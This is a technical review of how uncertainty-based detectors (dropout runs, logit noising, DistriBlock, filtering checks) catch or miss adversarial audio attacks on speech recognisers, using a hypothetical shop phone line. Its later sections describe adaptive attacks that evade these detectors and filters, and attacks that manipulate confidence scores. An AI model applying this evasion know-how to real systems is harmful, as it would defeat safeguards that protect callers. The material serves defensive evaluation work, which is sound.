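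Disagreement between transcripts helped identify errors. The strictest filter accepted an utterance only if every transcript differed from the reference by less than a tenth of its length. It accepted 7,000 of 100,000 utterances from TED talks, with 14% of their words transcribed wrongly, compared with 42% in the full set. The filter therefore rejected 93% of the utterances, although none had been altered. Transcripts also varied much more for telephone conversations than for news read aloud, so a detector tuned on clear recordings could flag a large share of honest callers on a phone line.

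The runs can also agree on a wrong transcript. In *On Unsupervised Uncertainty-Driven Speech Pseudo-Label Filtering and Model Calibration*, Dawalatabad, Khurana and colleagues (2022) applied the filter to YouTube speech after training on audiobooks. The first 1 to 2% of utterances it accepted had very high error rates, because the reference and all three samples were wrong in similar ways. Using more than six samples removed this group. But more runs don't help when the network is consistently wrong. In *SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of a cough-detection system, 20 dropout runs gave lower uncertainty for wrong answers than for right ones (0.451 against 0.571). Keeping only the more confident half of the answers reduced accuracy by 17.8 percentage points.

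### The cost of 50 runs

Fifty runs in sequence would be far too slow for a live call, judging by timings from Pizarro and colleagues. Their seven recognisers, all newer than the DeepSpeech version in the dropout test, each took between 13 and 63 seconds to transcribe 100 clips of up to five seconds on one graphics processor, or 0.13 to 0.63 seconds per clip. At that rate, fifty runs would take roughly 7 to 32 seconds. A detector that reads the output distributions of a single run added about 0.02 seconds.

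The runs don't depend on one another, so a company could spread them over several processors to shorten the caller's wait, but it would still pay for up to 50 times as much computing. The company could also run the check only before actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling an order. Khurana and colleagues used only three dropout runs because repeated beam search took a lot of computation, even though their experiment didn't have to run in real time. Seven runs, enough to remove the false agreement in the YouTube test, would take about 1 to 4 seconds at Pizarro's speeds.

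Park, Ji and Kim (2021), in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*, created disagreement with less computation by running DeepSpeech's network once, adding random noise to its raw scores for each character, and repeating only the decoding. In altered recordings, the highest score was usually 4 to 6 points above the second, while in ordinary speech the lead was often larger. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 therefore changed the altered transcripts more. The detector averaged the changes over four noisy transcripts and made no errors on 500 ordinary clips and 500 standard attacks fed directly into the software. Park and colleagues suggest that the highest score belongs to the attacker's phrase and the ones below it to the original speech, a conflict between two messages that should also raise entropy. They didn't test the method against an attacker who knew about it.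 *WaveGuard* (2021) alters the audio instead of the network or its scores, and compares the transcripts from before and after.

### Training examples and newer recognisers

The four-moment classifier learned its weights from altered recordings, so an operator needs examples of attacks before using it. In the experiment, these examples had the same target phrase as the test recordings. An operator could instead use only ordinary calls to set a threshold on the mean distance between transcriptions, but a threshold on the mean was one of the simpler methods that did worse than the classifier.

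The method also requires a network that was trained with dropout. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of attacks and defences, describes this requirement as a drastic limit on the image version. *Combining X-Vectors and Bayesian Batch Active Learning* (2024), which uses dropout runs to choose speech for people to transcribe, also assumes a network trained this way. If a network was trained without dropout, switching off some of its units may damage the transcripts of ordinary audio as well as those of altered audio.

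Khurana and colleagues' recogniser was a transformer, the type of network Whisper uses, so the disagreement measure also works on newer designs as a guide to ordinary errors. On Whisper, Bondarenko and colleagues tried two other sources of disagreement, a second recogniser and a copy of the audio stretched by one third. Neither identified wrong words consistently better than Whisper's own token scores, although the test set was small.

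No published work appears to test the 50-run detector against attacks on a newer recogniser. Pizarro and colleagues compared their detector with two older methods, neither of which used dropout. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, cite the dropout work and attack Whisper, but they test audio compression as the defence.

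## DistriBlock on seven recognisers

The digit experiment and the dropout experiment each used one kind of recogniser. DistriBlock, a detector that Pizarro and colleagues first posted in 2023 and presented in 2024, was tested on seven recognisers, four languages and five attacks, in the broadest test so far of whether uncertainty reveals adversarial audio. Against targeted attacks, its simplest form had an average AUROC of 0.989 on clean speech and 0.970 on noisy speech. Against untargeted attacks, the average ranged from 0.898 to 0.597, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

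### From output distributions to 24 scores

DistriBlock calculates six numbers at each step of a transcription. Four are the entropy and the highest, lowest and median token probabilities of that step's output distribution. The other two measure how much the distribution changes from one step to the next.

One measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a distribution *p* followed by a distribution *q*, it is

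*D*(*p*‖*q*) = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*q*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*q*₂) + … + *p*ᵥ ln(*p*ᵥ/*q*ᵥ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose one step gives the clear customer's distribution from the phone-line example, (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), and the next gives the altered recording's, (0.55, 0.40, 0.03, 0.02). The divergence is 0.50 nats, but it would be 1.21 nats if the steps were reversed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.15 nats in either order because it compares each distribution with the average of the two.

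To get one score per recording, DistriBlock takes the mean, median, minimum or maximum of a measure over all steps. Six measures and four ways of combining them give 24 scores. Pizarro and colleagues ranked all 24 by how well they separated 100 ordinary clips from 100 Carlini and Wagner attacks, averaged over the seven recognisers. Some of the results were:

| Score for the whole recording | Average AUROC |
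|---|---|
| Mean of the median token probability | 0.987 |
| Mean entropy | 0.987 |
| Highest entropy | 0.981 |
| Mean top probability | 0.962 |
| Lowest top probability | 0.952 |
| Mean Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.916 |
| Mean Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.672 |

On average, the top probability came fairly close to entropy at detecting adversarial audio, which is encouraging for companies whose recogniser returns only confidence scores. It was weaker on one of the two Mandarin recognisers, where the mean top probability had an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.985 for mean entropy.

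The mean and the highest entropy also did about equally well. But these attacks replaced whole sentences, so they probably disturbed most of the recording. The comparison doesn't show which score would work better when an attacker changes only a single word, such as "check" to "cancel".

The measures of change did worse, although Pizarro and colleagues had expected attacks to make the distributions change abruptly from one step to the next. Five of the seven recognisers output one token per step, as Whisper does, so neighbouring steps usually involve different tokens and the distributions change abruptly in ordinary speech too. This can't be the whole explanation, because the German recogniser works frame by frame and mean Jensen–Shannon divergence still had an AUROC of only 0.593 on it.

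### Why the median probability rises

The median token probability can indicate uncertainty because token probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the leading token loses goes to the others. It is still an odd measure, because in a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens it is the probability of a token ranked around 2,500th, which has nothing to do with what the caller said.

Suppose "cancel" has a probability of 0.97 and the other 4,999 tokens share the remaining 0.03 equally. The median probability is then 0.000006. If "cancel" drops to 0.55 and the others share 0.45 equally, the median rises fifteenfold to 0.00009, although the top probability has fallen by less than half.

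But the median rises only if the lost probability spreads across many tokens. If "cancel" drops to 0.55 and "check" alone takes 0.42, the remaining tokens still share 0.03. The median stays at 0.000006, but entropy increases from 0.39 to 1.05 nats.

One explanation for why recognisers are uncertain about altered audio is that it carries two conflicting messages. A conflict between "check" and "cancel" would raise the entropy but leave the median almost unchanged, so the median's success suggests that attacks also add probability to thousands of tokens that fit neither message. Park and colleagues had found that the top raw score has a smaller lead over the runner-up in altered recordings. If its lead over all the other tokens shrinks as well, the median would rise. The median's success surprised Pizarro and colleagues, who wrote that it "remains to be understood".

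### Three kinds of detector

Like the digit detector, the simplest detector fits a normal distribution to one score. For the main results, Pizarro and colleagues used the mean of the median token probability as that score on all seven recognisers.

The second kind combines several single-score detectors by majority vote. Pizarro and colleagues tried combining the best three, five, seven and nine. With three detectors, a call goes to a member of staff if at least two flag it as suspicious.

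The third kind of detector is a small neural network that takes the full set of measures as input and has three layers of 72 units each. It was trained on only 80 ordinary clips and 80 Carlini and Wagner attacks.

Fitting the single-score detector's curve requires no attacks, but Pizarro and colleagues used attacks to rank the scores and choose the thresholds. The detector's results therefore depend on both attacks and ordinary speech.

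### The recognisers and the attacks

The seven recognisers follow three designs. The wav2vec recognisers produce one distribution per frame, as DeepSpeech does, but start from a network already trained on large amounts of untranscribed speech. The LSTM recognisers use a recurrent network to write one token at a time. The transformer recognisers also write one token at a time, but with the type of network that Whisper uses. The table shows the percentage of words each recogniser got wrong on 100 clips, before and after the researchers added background noise and room echo.

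| Recogniser | Tokens | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 500 | 15.7% | 31.7% |
| LSTM, English | 1,000 | 5.4% | 8.5% |
| LSTM, English, with language model | 5,000 | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| wav2vec, Mandarin | 21,128 | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| wav2vec, German | 32 | 8.7% | 16.1% |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 5,000 | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| Transformer, English | 5,000 | 3.1% | 11.9% |

The English clips come from audiobooks, the Mandarin clips from a public collection called Aishell, and the Italian and German clips from Common Voice. The Common Voice recordings already contain some noise and echo.

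Two of the attacks, the Carlini and Wagner attack and the psychoacoustic attack, are targeted. Each clip had its own target, a sentence from the same collection with as many tokens as the original. This is a more varied test than the dropout experiment, which used one phrase throughout. Depending on the recogniser, 97 to 100% of the attacks produced the exact target sentence. For the Carlini and Wagner attack, the noise was on average 31 to 54 decibels quieter than the speech. Each attack was made for one recogniser, and when the researchers played it to another for the same language, almost none of the target words appeared.

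The other three attacks are untargeted:

- Projected gradient descent uses the recogniser's internals to make the correct transcript as unlikely as possible without exceeding a fixed noise limit.
- The genetic attack needs no access to the internals. It tries out many small changes and builds on the ones that work best.
- The Kenansville attack adds nothing. It deletes the faintest frequency components of a recording, here up to a tenth of the signal's power. Its inventors also tried it over phone calls.

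None of the five attacks tried to avoid detection. Pizarro and colleagues also built an attack that did, and it got past DistriBlock, but only with much louder noise.

### Results on targeted attacks

Pizarro and colleagues compared DistriBlock with two older detectors. One of them, noise flooding, which Rajaratnam and Kalita introduced in 2018, adds random noise to a recording until the transcript changes. An altered recording should need less noise, because its false transcript depends on a finely tuned disturbance. Rajaratnam and Kalita had tested the method only on a classifier for ten spoken words, against the genetic attack.

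Temporal dependency, which Yang and colleagues published in 2019, transcribes part of a recording separately and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. In an ordinary call, the first half of "please check my order" should give "please check" whether or not the rest follows. An attack tuned to the whole recording may fail when half of it is missing, so the first half alone might give "please check" while the full recording gives "please cancel my order".

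The table gives the average AUROC over the seven recognisers.

| Attack and ordinary speech | Single score | Neural network | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, clean | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.896 | 0.953 |
| Carlini and Wagner, noisy | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0.948 | 0.933 |
| Psychoacoustic, clean | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.902 | 0.959 |

DistriBlock did best on average, but on the Mandarin wav2vec recogniser, temporal dependency scored slightly higher on clean speech (0.994 against 0.990) and clearly higher on noisy speech (0.982 against 0.957).

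The noisy speech serves as a control for audio quality. Its background noise was only about 5 to 8 decibels quieter than the speech, far louder than the noise the attacks added. The attacks still produced more suspicious scores in most cases, so poor audio can't account for the difference. However, the recognisers were trained on speech with added noise, which may have kept their confidence fairly high on the noisy clips. A bad phone connection or an unfamiliar accent could affect them more.

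The weakest result was an AUROC of 0.951 on clean speech, for the English LSTM recogniser with a language model. A different score, the highest top probability of any step, reached 0.995 on that recogniser but only 0.471 on the Mandarin wav2vec recogniser. An operator would therefore need examples of attacks to find the right score for a particular recogniser.

### What happened at a fixed threshold

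Pizarro and colleagues also report results for the single-score detector with one threshold per recogniser. It averaged 91.6% accuracy on targeted attacks, with a false positive rate of about 1%. On untargeted attacks, its accuracy was 69.5% and its false positive rate was 49%.

The second rate is impossible if taken literally. Both tests used the same thresholds and clean clips, so the share of ordinary clips flagged can't depend on the attack. In the detailed counts for the Italian recogniser, there are 96 "true positives" for every attack on clean speech, but the number of "false positives" is 0 for the Carlini and Wagner attack and 23, 84 and 40 for the three untargeted ones. "Positive" must therefore mean ordinary speech here, and a "false positive" is an attack that the detector missed.

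The next table gives the same counts in the usual terms. Each figure is out of 100 clips, except those in the targeted attacks column, which are out of 200.

| Recogniser | Clean clips flagged | Noisy clips flagged | Targeted missed | Gradient missed | Genetic missed | Kenansville missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 4 | 23 | 1 | 23 | 84 | 40 |
| LSTM, English | 0 | 2 | 6 | 48 | 99 | 35 |
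| LSTM, English, with language model | 33 | 41 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 26 |
| wav2vec, Mandarin | 19 | 30 | 0 | 26 | 62 | 5 |
| wav2vec, German | 2 | 9 | 0 | 71 | 94 | 34 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 25 | 31 | 0 | 34 | 48 | 0 |
| Transformer, English | 0 | 7 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| Average | 12% | 20% | 0.6% | 43% | 77% | 28% |

The detector missed fewer than 1% of the targeted attacks, but it flagged 12% of clean clips and 20% of noisy ones. At those rates, the shop's phone line would produce 120 to 200 false alarms per 1,000 ordinary calls, and the staff can check about ten. The older detectors, noise flooding and temporal dependency, flagged 26% and 21% of clean clips and missed slightly more attacks.

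In the targeted tests, the detector correctly labelled 84% of the clean and noisy clips and 99% of the attacks, for an average accuracy of 91.6%. In the untargeted tests, it correctly labelled 88% of the clean clips, but average accuracy fell to 69.5% because it caught only 51% of the attacks.

The way Pizarro and colleagues chose the thresholds explains much of this. If "positive" means ordinary speech there too, they let through up to 1% of the Carlini and Wagner attacks, as long as at least half of the ordinary clips passed. This puts the threshold at the edge of the attack scores, wherever the ordinary scores are. For the English transformer, the two groups of scores were far apart and the threshold was close to the attacks, so the detector flagged no ordinary clips but missed attacks that looked less suspicious than Carlini and Wagner's. For the English recogniser with a language model,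 the groups overlapped and the threshold fell among the ordinary scores, so the detector caught every gradient-based attack but also flagged a third of the ordinary clips.

In that last case, majority voting with seven votes cut the false alarms from 33 to 5 of the 100 clean clips, and the detector still missed one Carlini and Wagner attack. Averaged over all seven recognisers, however, the detector flagged 13% of clean clips with seven votes, no better than with the single score.

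### Untargeted attacks

A badly placed threshold doesn't affect the AUROC, and that fell too. Pizarro and colleagues compared the untargeted attacks only with clean speech.

| Attack | Single score | Neural network | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.866 | 0.796 | 0.796 | 0.742 |
| Genetic | 0.597 | 0.694 | 0.594 | 0.550 |
| Kenansville | 0.898 | 0.919 | 0.816 | 0.783 |

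The gradient-based attack is the clearest evidence that an attack can succeed without causing much uncertainty. On the English transformer, it changed every transcript and raised the word error rate to slightly above 100%. Its noise was also louder than the Carlini and Wagner attack's, at 27 decibels below the speech compared with 54. Yet the detector caught all 100 Carlini and Wagner attacks and none of the gradient-based ones, for which the AUROC was 0.750.

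A likely reason is that only the Carlini and Wagner attack is designed to be as quiet as possible, which favours wrong words that the recogniser finds only slightly more probable than the alternatives. The gradient-based attack only has to stay within a noise limit, so it can use all the noise allowed to push the recogniser away from the correct words. The recogniser may then find the wrong words far more probable than the alternatives, as in Smith and Gal's image attacks. The effect depends on the recogniser, though, since the AUROC for the gradient-based attack reached 0.998 on the English recogniser with a language model.

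Pizarro and colleagues suggest that the genetic attack was hard to detect because it often had little effect. Only 18 to 44% of the words came out wrong, depending on the recogniser, and 4 to 23% of the clips kept their original transcript but still counted as attacks. A mean over the whole recording also hides a change of only one or two words.

The Kenansville result is harder to interpret because the attack deletes parts of the sound, which leaves the audio worse than in the clean clips. Part of the 0.898 may reflect that difference in quality. But noise alone doesn't explain it, since the English transformer's detector flagged 47 of the 100 Kenansville clips and 7 of the noisy ones, although the two sets were similarly distorted by one standard measure. The Kenansville clips also caused many more errors, 41% of words compared with 12%, so the score may partly reflect how badly the recogniser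 is performing.

At its published thresholds, the neural network missed only 15% of the untargeted attacks, but it also flagged 47% of the clean clips, compared with about 7% in the tests with Carlini and Wagner attacks. Its threshold evidently changed between tests, so its low miss rate doesn't show that it generalised better than the single score.

Pizarro and colleagues consider untargeted attacks less threatening and note that people can easily hear the noise. But audible noise is less of a safeguard on an automated line, where nobody listens to a call unless the software flags it.

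### Small samples of short clips

Every test used 100 ordinary clips and 100 attacks, and no clip was longer than five seconds. Pizarro and colleagues kept the clips short because computing an attack on a longer one can take up to an hour.

A hundred clips are too few to measure the low false positive rate that a phone line needs. The detector flagged none of the 100 clean clips on two recognisers, the English transformer and the English LSTM without a language model. If its true false positive rate were 3%, the chance of flagging none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result therefore rules out only rates above about 3%. If the true rate were 1%, the detector would flag none more than a third of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean clips with no false alarms.

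Pizarro and colleagues drew the clips once per speech collection, so the seven recognisers were not tested on seven independent samples. The three English recognisers transcribed the same 100 test clips, and the two Mandarin ones shared another 100. All the tests together contain 400 different ordinary recordings, plus their noisy versions.

Pizarro and colleagues also checked whether the number of words mattered. The AUROC was above 0.98 at every length except four words, where it was 0.917. But they split 100 clips into as many as nine groups, so most groups had only a few clips, and the longest group ranged from ten words up to what a person can say in five seconds. A real call lasts much longer, so one planted word would have little effect on the mean.

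### Whisper and later tests

In 2026, Pizarro and colleagues tested DistriBlock again on 12 English recognisers, including three versions of Whisper. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original study, and no independent team appears to have published a replication. The new test used 200 targeted attacks and 200 ordinary clips per recogniser. On the nine non-Whisper recognisers, DistriBlock's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.99, in line with the earlier results.

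The Whisper versions differ in the number format used during training. A computer can store a network's numbers in 32 bits or, less precisely, in 16. The two common 16-bit formats are FP16 and BF16.

| Whisper version | DistriBlock | Temporal dependency | Noise flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| FP16 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| BF16 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Uncertainty therefore separates standard attacks from ordinary speech on Whisper too. Temporal dependency was ahead on two of the three versions, but only by 0.01, which could easily be chance with samples of this size. It also failed on clips of one or two words, which the researchers had to leave out. Noise flooding was slow, taking 7.36 seconds per clip on one of the non-Whisper recognisers.

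These results have a narrower basis than the original ones. The researchers trained all three versions of Whisper further on audiobooks and tested them on audiobooks, so the figures may not apply to the standard model on phone calls. They added no background noise to the ordinary clips, although the data included some difficult recordings, and they tried no untargeted attacks. They give only AUROCs for the detectors, which don't show how many honest callers a Whisper-based system would flag.

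The 2026 work mainly aimed to introduce a new detector, which transcribes each recording in all three number formats and checks whether the texts disagree. The formats round numbers slightly differently, which rarely matters for ordinary speech but can disrupt an attack tuned to one of them. The detector takes three runs, compared with the dropout detector's 50, and doesn't require a network trained with dropout. On the Whisper versions, its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.86, below DistriBlock's.

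Combining mean entropy with the disagreement between formats worked better than using either signal alone. On three German recognisers, DistriBlock had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.96 and the new detector 0.86 to 0.94. The combined detector reached 0.98 to 0.99 on 100 Carlini and Wagner attacks and 100 ordinary clips. The researchers didn't report its results on Whisper.

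## Attackers who know about the detector

Almost all the detection results so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows that a phone line flags uncertain transcripts will also try to keep the uncertainty score in the normal range while producing the false transcript. When researchers have tested attacks of this kind, detectors based on uncertainty have usually failed, and DistriBlock did too. The main remaining argument for these detectors is that evading them makes an attack louder, but the evidence for that is mixed.

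### Ten image detectors

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors for altered images, taken from seven recent papers. They first used a strong attack that was not designed to evade the detectors, and six did much worse than their designers had believed. When they then tailored an attack to each detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two made attacks harder only on simple images.

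One of the ten detectors worked on handwritten digits because the edges of a normal digit image are almost always blank, and the attacks left faint marks there. Colour photographs don't have blank edges, and on them the detector found no difference between altered and normal images. High entropy in altered speech could likewise be a side effect of how current attacks work.

Feinman and colleagues' dropout method, the forerunner of the 50-run speech detector, was the hardest detector to defeat. When attackers didn't know about it, it caught 75% of attacks on digits and 95% of those on small colour photographs. It still caught 60% of the altered images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed to evade it, but their second version fooled it 98% of the time. The average change to the image rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on their scale for digits, close to the point where people notice, and fivefold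 for photographs, where it stayed invisible.

An attacker who had only a similar network, trained on other data, still fooled the dropout detector on 90% of digits, and on 98% when the changes to the digits were 15% larger. But Carlini and Wagner called the dropout detector the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and they thought randomness was the most promising direction for future work on detection.

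A test that uses only one tailored attack can overstate a detector's robustness. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first tailored attack and not tried the second, the dropout detector would have looked fairly robust. They found that the most obvious way to attack a detector often made it seem much stronger than it was.

### Why uncertainty can fall again

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages in an attack on an image classifier. Uncertainty first rises as the gap between the right answer's score and the others shrinks. If the attack continues, the wrong answer's score rises well above all the others and uncertainty falls again.

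In the phone-line example, the recogniser might start with a probability of 0.97 for "check" and an entropy of 0.17 nats. When "cancel" leads by 0.55 to 0.40, entropy rises to 0.88. If "cancel" then reaches 0.97, entropy falls back to 0.17, the same as for a customer who really wants to cancel. An entropy detector can catch the attack only in the middle of this process. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) reports a similar result for an image attack, where uncertainty tracked the attack's strength only around the point where the classifier's answer began to change.

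Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, tested whether altered inputs could make a model give wrong answers with confidence above 0.95 and no more uncertainty than it had about the original inputs. The model was a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that reports its uncertainty along with each prediction. The attack changed the model's answer every time, but confidence was often about 0.948, just short of the goal.

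To keep uncertainty low, the attacker had to alter the inputs at most slightly more than in an attack that aimed only for high confidence. The average change to the input rose from 0.029 to 0.030 for images of threes and eights, stayed at 0.053 for ones and nines, and rose from 0.006 to 0.008 for spam emails. When Grosse and colleagues gave the same altered inputs to Bayesian neural networks, which the attack had not targeted, these networks also misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. The researchers concluded that such measures can't serve as a defence.

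However, their tasks were very small. Each had only two possible answers, and the Gaussian process classifier learned from 750 examples. A speech attack must produce the right token at every step of a sentence while keeping the uncertainty of the whole recording normal, which could be much harder.

### DistriBlock's adaptive test

Pizarro and colleagues tested this on their own detector. For each of the seven recognisers, they took 100 successful Carlini and Wagner attacks and altered them further so that their detector scores would resemble those of ordinary speech. Nearly all the altered recordings still produced the exact target sentence.

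| Detector | Average accuracy on adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Single score | 45.4% |
| Majority of three scores | 49.9% |
| Majority of seven scores | 50.9% |
| Majority of nine scores | 60.5% |
| Neural network | 54.1% |

Half of the test recordings were ordinary speech, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The single-score detector had averaged 91.6% on targeted attacks that were not designed to evade it. The vote of nine did better than the others mainly because it reached 90% on the German recogniser, though it reached only 38% on the Mandarin transformer.

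Some results were below 50% because the attack moved the scores of altered recordings so close to the average for ordinary speech that many looked more typical than real recordings. With the best score for each recogniser, the AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.43. A defender could also flag recordings that look too typical, but an attacker who knew this could aim for a slightly less typical score.

The altered recordings had become much noisier, so Pizarro and colleagues added a second check. It removes sound above 7 kHz and then applies spectral gating, which estimates a noise level for each frequency band and suppresses anything quieter. The recogniser transcribes the recording before and after filtering, and a large difference between the transcripts raises an alarm. Filtering might change the transcript of an altered call from "please cancel my order" to "please check my order", but it should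 leave the transcript of an ordinary call the same.

For attacks aimed at the single score, this check labelled 92.4% of recordings correctly by counting word differences and 93.1% by counting character differences. For attacks aimed at the neural network detector, it labelled 96.6% and 97.2% correctly. Accuracy was again lowest for the Mandarin transformer, at 75% for attacks on the single score and 89% for attacks on the neural network.

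With noisy ordinary speech in place of clean speech, average accuracy fell only slightly, to 90.4% and 91.0%, but it fell more on some recognisers. On the Italian one, accuracy by word count fell by 4.5 percentage points whichever detector the attack had targeted. This suggests that the check missed as many attacks as before and that all the new errors were false alarms. That would be nine more false alarms per 100 ordinary clips, while the shop's staff can handle about one in total.

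### Does evasion always cost audibility?

Pizarro and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack can evade DistriBlock only by adding noise so loud that people can hear it and filtering can expose it. In their main test, evasion made the noise 19 to 40 decibels louder, and 40 decibels is a hundredfold increase in amplitude.

The paper's appendix complicates this argument with results for several other versions of the adaptive attack, all quieter than the one in the main test. Most barely affected the detector, whose AUROC usually stayed above 0.95, but two were much better at evading it. The next table shows the more successful of the two for each recogniser. The noise figures are decibels below the speech, so a higher number means quieter noise.

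| Recogniser | Noise, standard attack | Noise, main adaptive attack | Noise, quieter adaptive attack | AUROC, quieter adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 45 | 18 | 27 | 0.47 |
| LSTM, English | 33 | 14 | 24 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, English, with language model | 36 | 17 | 30 | 0.74 |
| wav2vec, Mandarin | 31 | 5 | 30 | 0.52 |
| wav2vec, German | 51 | 11 | 42 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 49 | 9 | 36 | 0.53 |
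| Transformer, English | 54 | 16 | 40 | 0.76 |

On five of the seven recognisers, a quieter attack reduced the detector's performance to about chance. For the Mandarin wav2vec recogniser, evading the detector raised the noise by only 1.5 decibels. On the German recogniser, the evasive noise was 42 decibels below the speech, quieter than in Carlini and Wagner's original audio attack, where it was 31 decibels below. Only some of Pizarro and colleagues' results support their claim that DistriBlock was highly robust in the settings with less noise. The attack versions that failed are weak evidence of robustness, since an attacker would choose one that worked.

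The two English recognisers with a language model held up better, at 0.74 and 0.76, so evasion may be harder on some systems. The tests can't rule out that nobody had yet found a good attack on these two.

On an automated line, software would have to check for the loud noise, but honest callers have noisy lines too. The peak noise in the main adaptive attack was no louder than the peak background noise in the ordinary noisy clips on any of the seven recognisers, though the average noise over the whole recording was louder on five of them.

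Pizarro and colleagues report filter results only for the loud attacks. The filter might also catch the quieter ones, because faint, finely tuned noise is often easy to disrupt. In *WaveGuard*, a filter check perfectly separated standard Carlini and Wagner attacks from ordinary speech, even though the attacks' noise was very quiet. Whether filtering works may therefore depend less on how loud the attack is than on whether the attacker prepared for the filter.

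### An attacker who plans for the filter

No published test appears to have attacked DistriBlock's filter check directly. *WaveGuard* provides the closest evidence. It also compares transcripts from before and after the audio is processed, and it tests attacks that take the processing into account. The tests used DeepSpeech and 100 clips from Common Voice. When the system had no defence, the attack's noise was 45 decibels below the speech.

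| Processing before the second transcript | AUROC, unaware attack | AUROC, aware attack | Noise, aware attack (decibels below speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning down the lowest and highest frequencies | 1.00 | 0.45 | 44 |
| Storing the sound less precisely | 0.99 | 0.11 | 37 |
| Lowering the sampling rate and restoring it | 1.00 | 0.31 | 33 |
| Rebuilding the sound from a Mel spectrogram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 29 |
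| Rebuilding the sound by linear predictive coding | 1.00 | 0.94 | 29 |

When the attacker planned for the filter, the detector's performance fell from perfect to slightly worse than chance, and the noise became only about one decibel louder. If DistriBlock's filter is equally easy to anticipate, it adds little protection against an informed attacker.

The last two methods were much more robust. A Mel spectrogram records how much energy the sound has in frequency bands spaced roughly as people hear them, and linear predictive coding describes speech using a simple model of the vocal tract. Both discard much of the original waveform, so an attack has to work through what remains. When the added noise was 29 decibels below the speech, most of the aware attacks couldn't produce their target phrase even in the unprocessed recording. They defeated the two methods only when the noise was 15 to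 17 decibels below the speech, which is clearly audible. The attacks had to be audible because of this particular kind of processing, which an operator would have to choose deliberately.

Unlike the filter in *WaveGuard*, DistriBlock's spectral gating adapts to the noise in each recording. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports a test of gating, using the same noise-reduction software, on an audio-language model, which takes sound as input. At full strength, gating stopped every attack that had been played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. But when the researchers fed the altered files directly into the model, 70% of the attacks still worked against full-strength gating, and all of them worked at three-quarters strength or less. These attacks were not designed to withstand gating.

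An attack that survives filtering produces the same false transcript with and without the filter, so comparing the two transcripts does not reveal it. Removing high frequencies, as DistriBlock does, might have stopped some of the attacks in that test, and speech recognisers may react differently from an audio-language model. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that gating would expose an attacker who had prepared for it.

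Earlier defences of this type have a poor record. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated blurred each image before classifying it. Blurring stopped 80% of the attacks that only just changed the label and were made without knowledge of the blur, but an attack that allowed for the blur needed no larger change to the image. One of the older methods that DistriBlock outperformed was temporal dependency, which later work cited in *WaveGuard* fooled every time with very little added noise. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) still describes such defences as liable to fail when attackers account for the processing.

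*WaveGuard* argues that speech may be harder to attack than images in this respect, because the attack must produce the same whole sentence before and after processing, rather than a single wrong label. An attacker facing both DistriBlock and a filter would also have to keep the uncertainty normal. Meeting all these conditions may require more noise than getting past either check alone, but this is an untested guess.

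### Attacks on the uncertainty score itself

An attacker may also leave the transcript alone and change only how certain the system appears. Ledda and colleagues distinguish between overconfidence attacks, which lower uncertainty so that people trust unreliable answers, and underconfidence attacks, which raise it so that people distrust reliable ones. In their example of an underconfidence attack, a doctor uses uncertainty to decide which scans need a closer look, so raising the uncertainty of correct results makes the doctor recheck scans unnecessarily. On the shop's phone line, an attacker could cause the recogniser to transcribe "please check my order" correctly but with so little confidence that the call goes to a member of staff, and enough such calls could overload the queue.

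Ledda and colleagues ran only overconfidence attacks, all on images. These changed uncertainty more effectively than attacks that also had to cause a wrong answer. In one test, models had to reject doubtful images from a set of 600 familiar and 900 unfamiliar ones. As the attacks on the unfamiliar images grew stronger, the models began to reject the familiar images first. An ensemble of five networks was the easiest target, although researchers generally regard ensembles as a good source of uncertainty estimates.

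In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) raised and lowered the confidence of image classifiers without changing any predicted labels. Some of their attacks needed only a small number of queries and no access to the model's internals. An attacker also doesn't need to know the correct answer, because raising or lowering the confidence of the model's current answer is enough (*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, 2024).

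The worst case combines the two directions by making every wrong answer fully confident and every right answer as doubtful as possible. For a classifier with *K* possible answers that is right a share *q* of the time, Obadinma and colleagues show that the expected calibration error can then reach 1 − *q*/*K*. Wrong answers, a share 1 − *q* of the total, have a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0, so their gap is 1. Right answers have an accuracy of 1 and a confidence that can fall to about 1/*K*, so their gap is 1 − 1/*K*. The weighted sum is

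(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − 1/*K*) = 1 − *q*/*K*.

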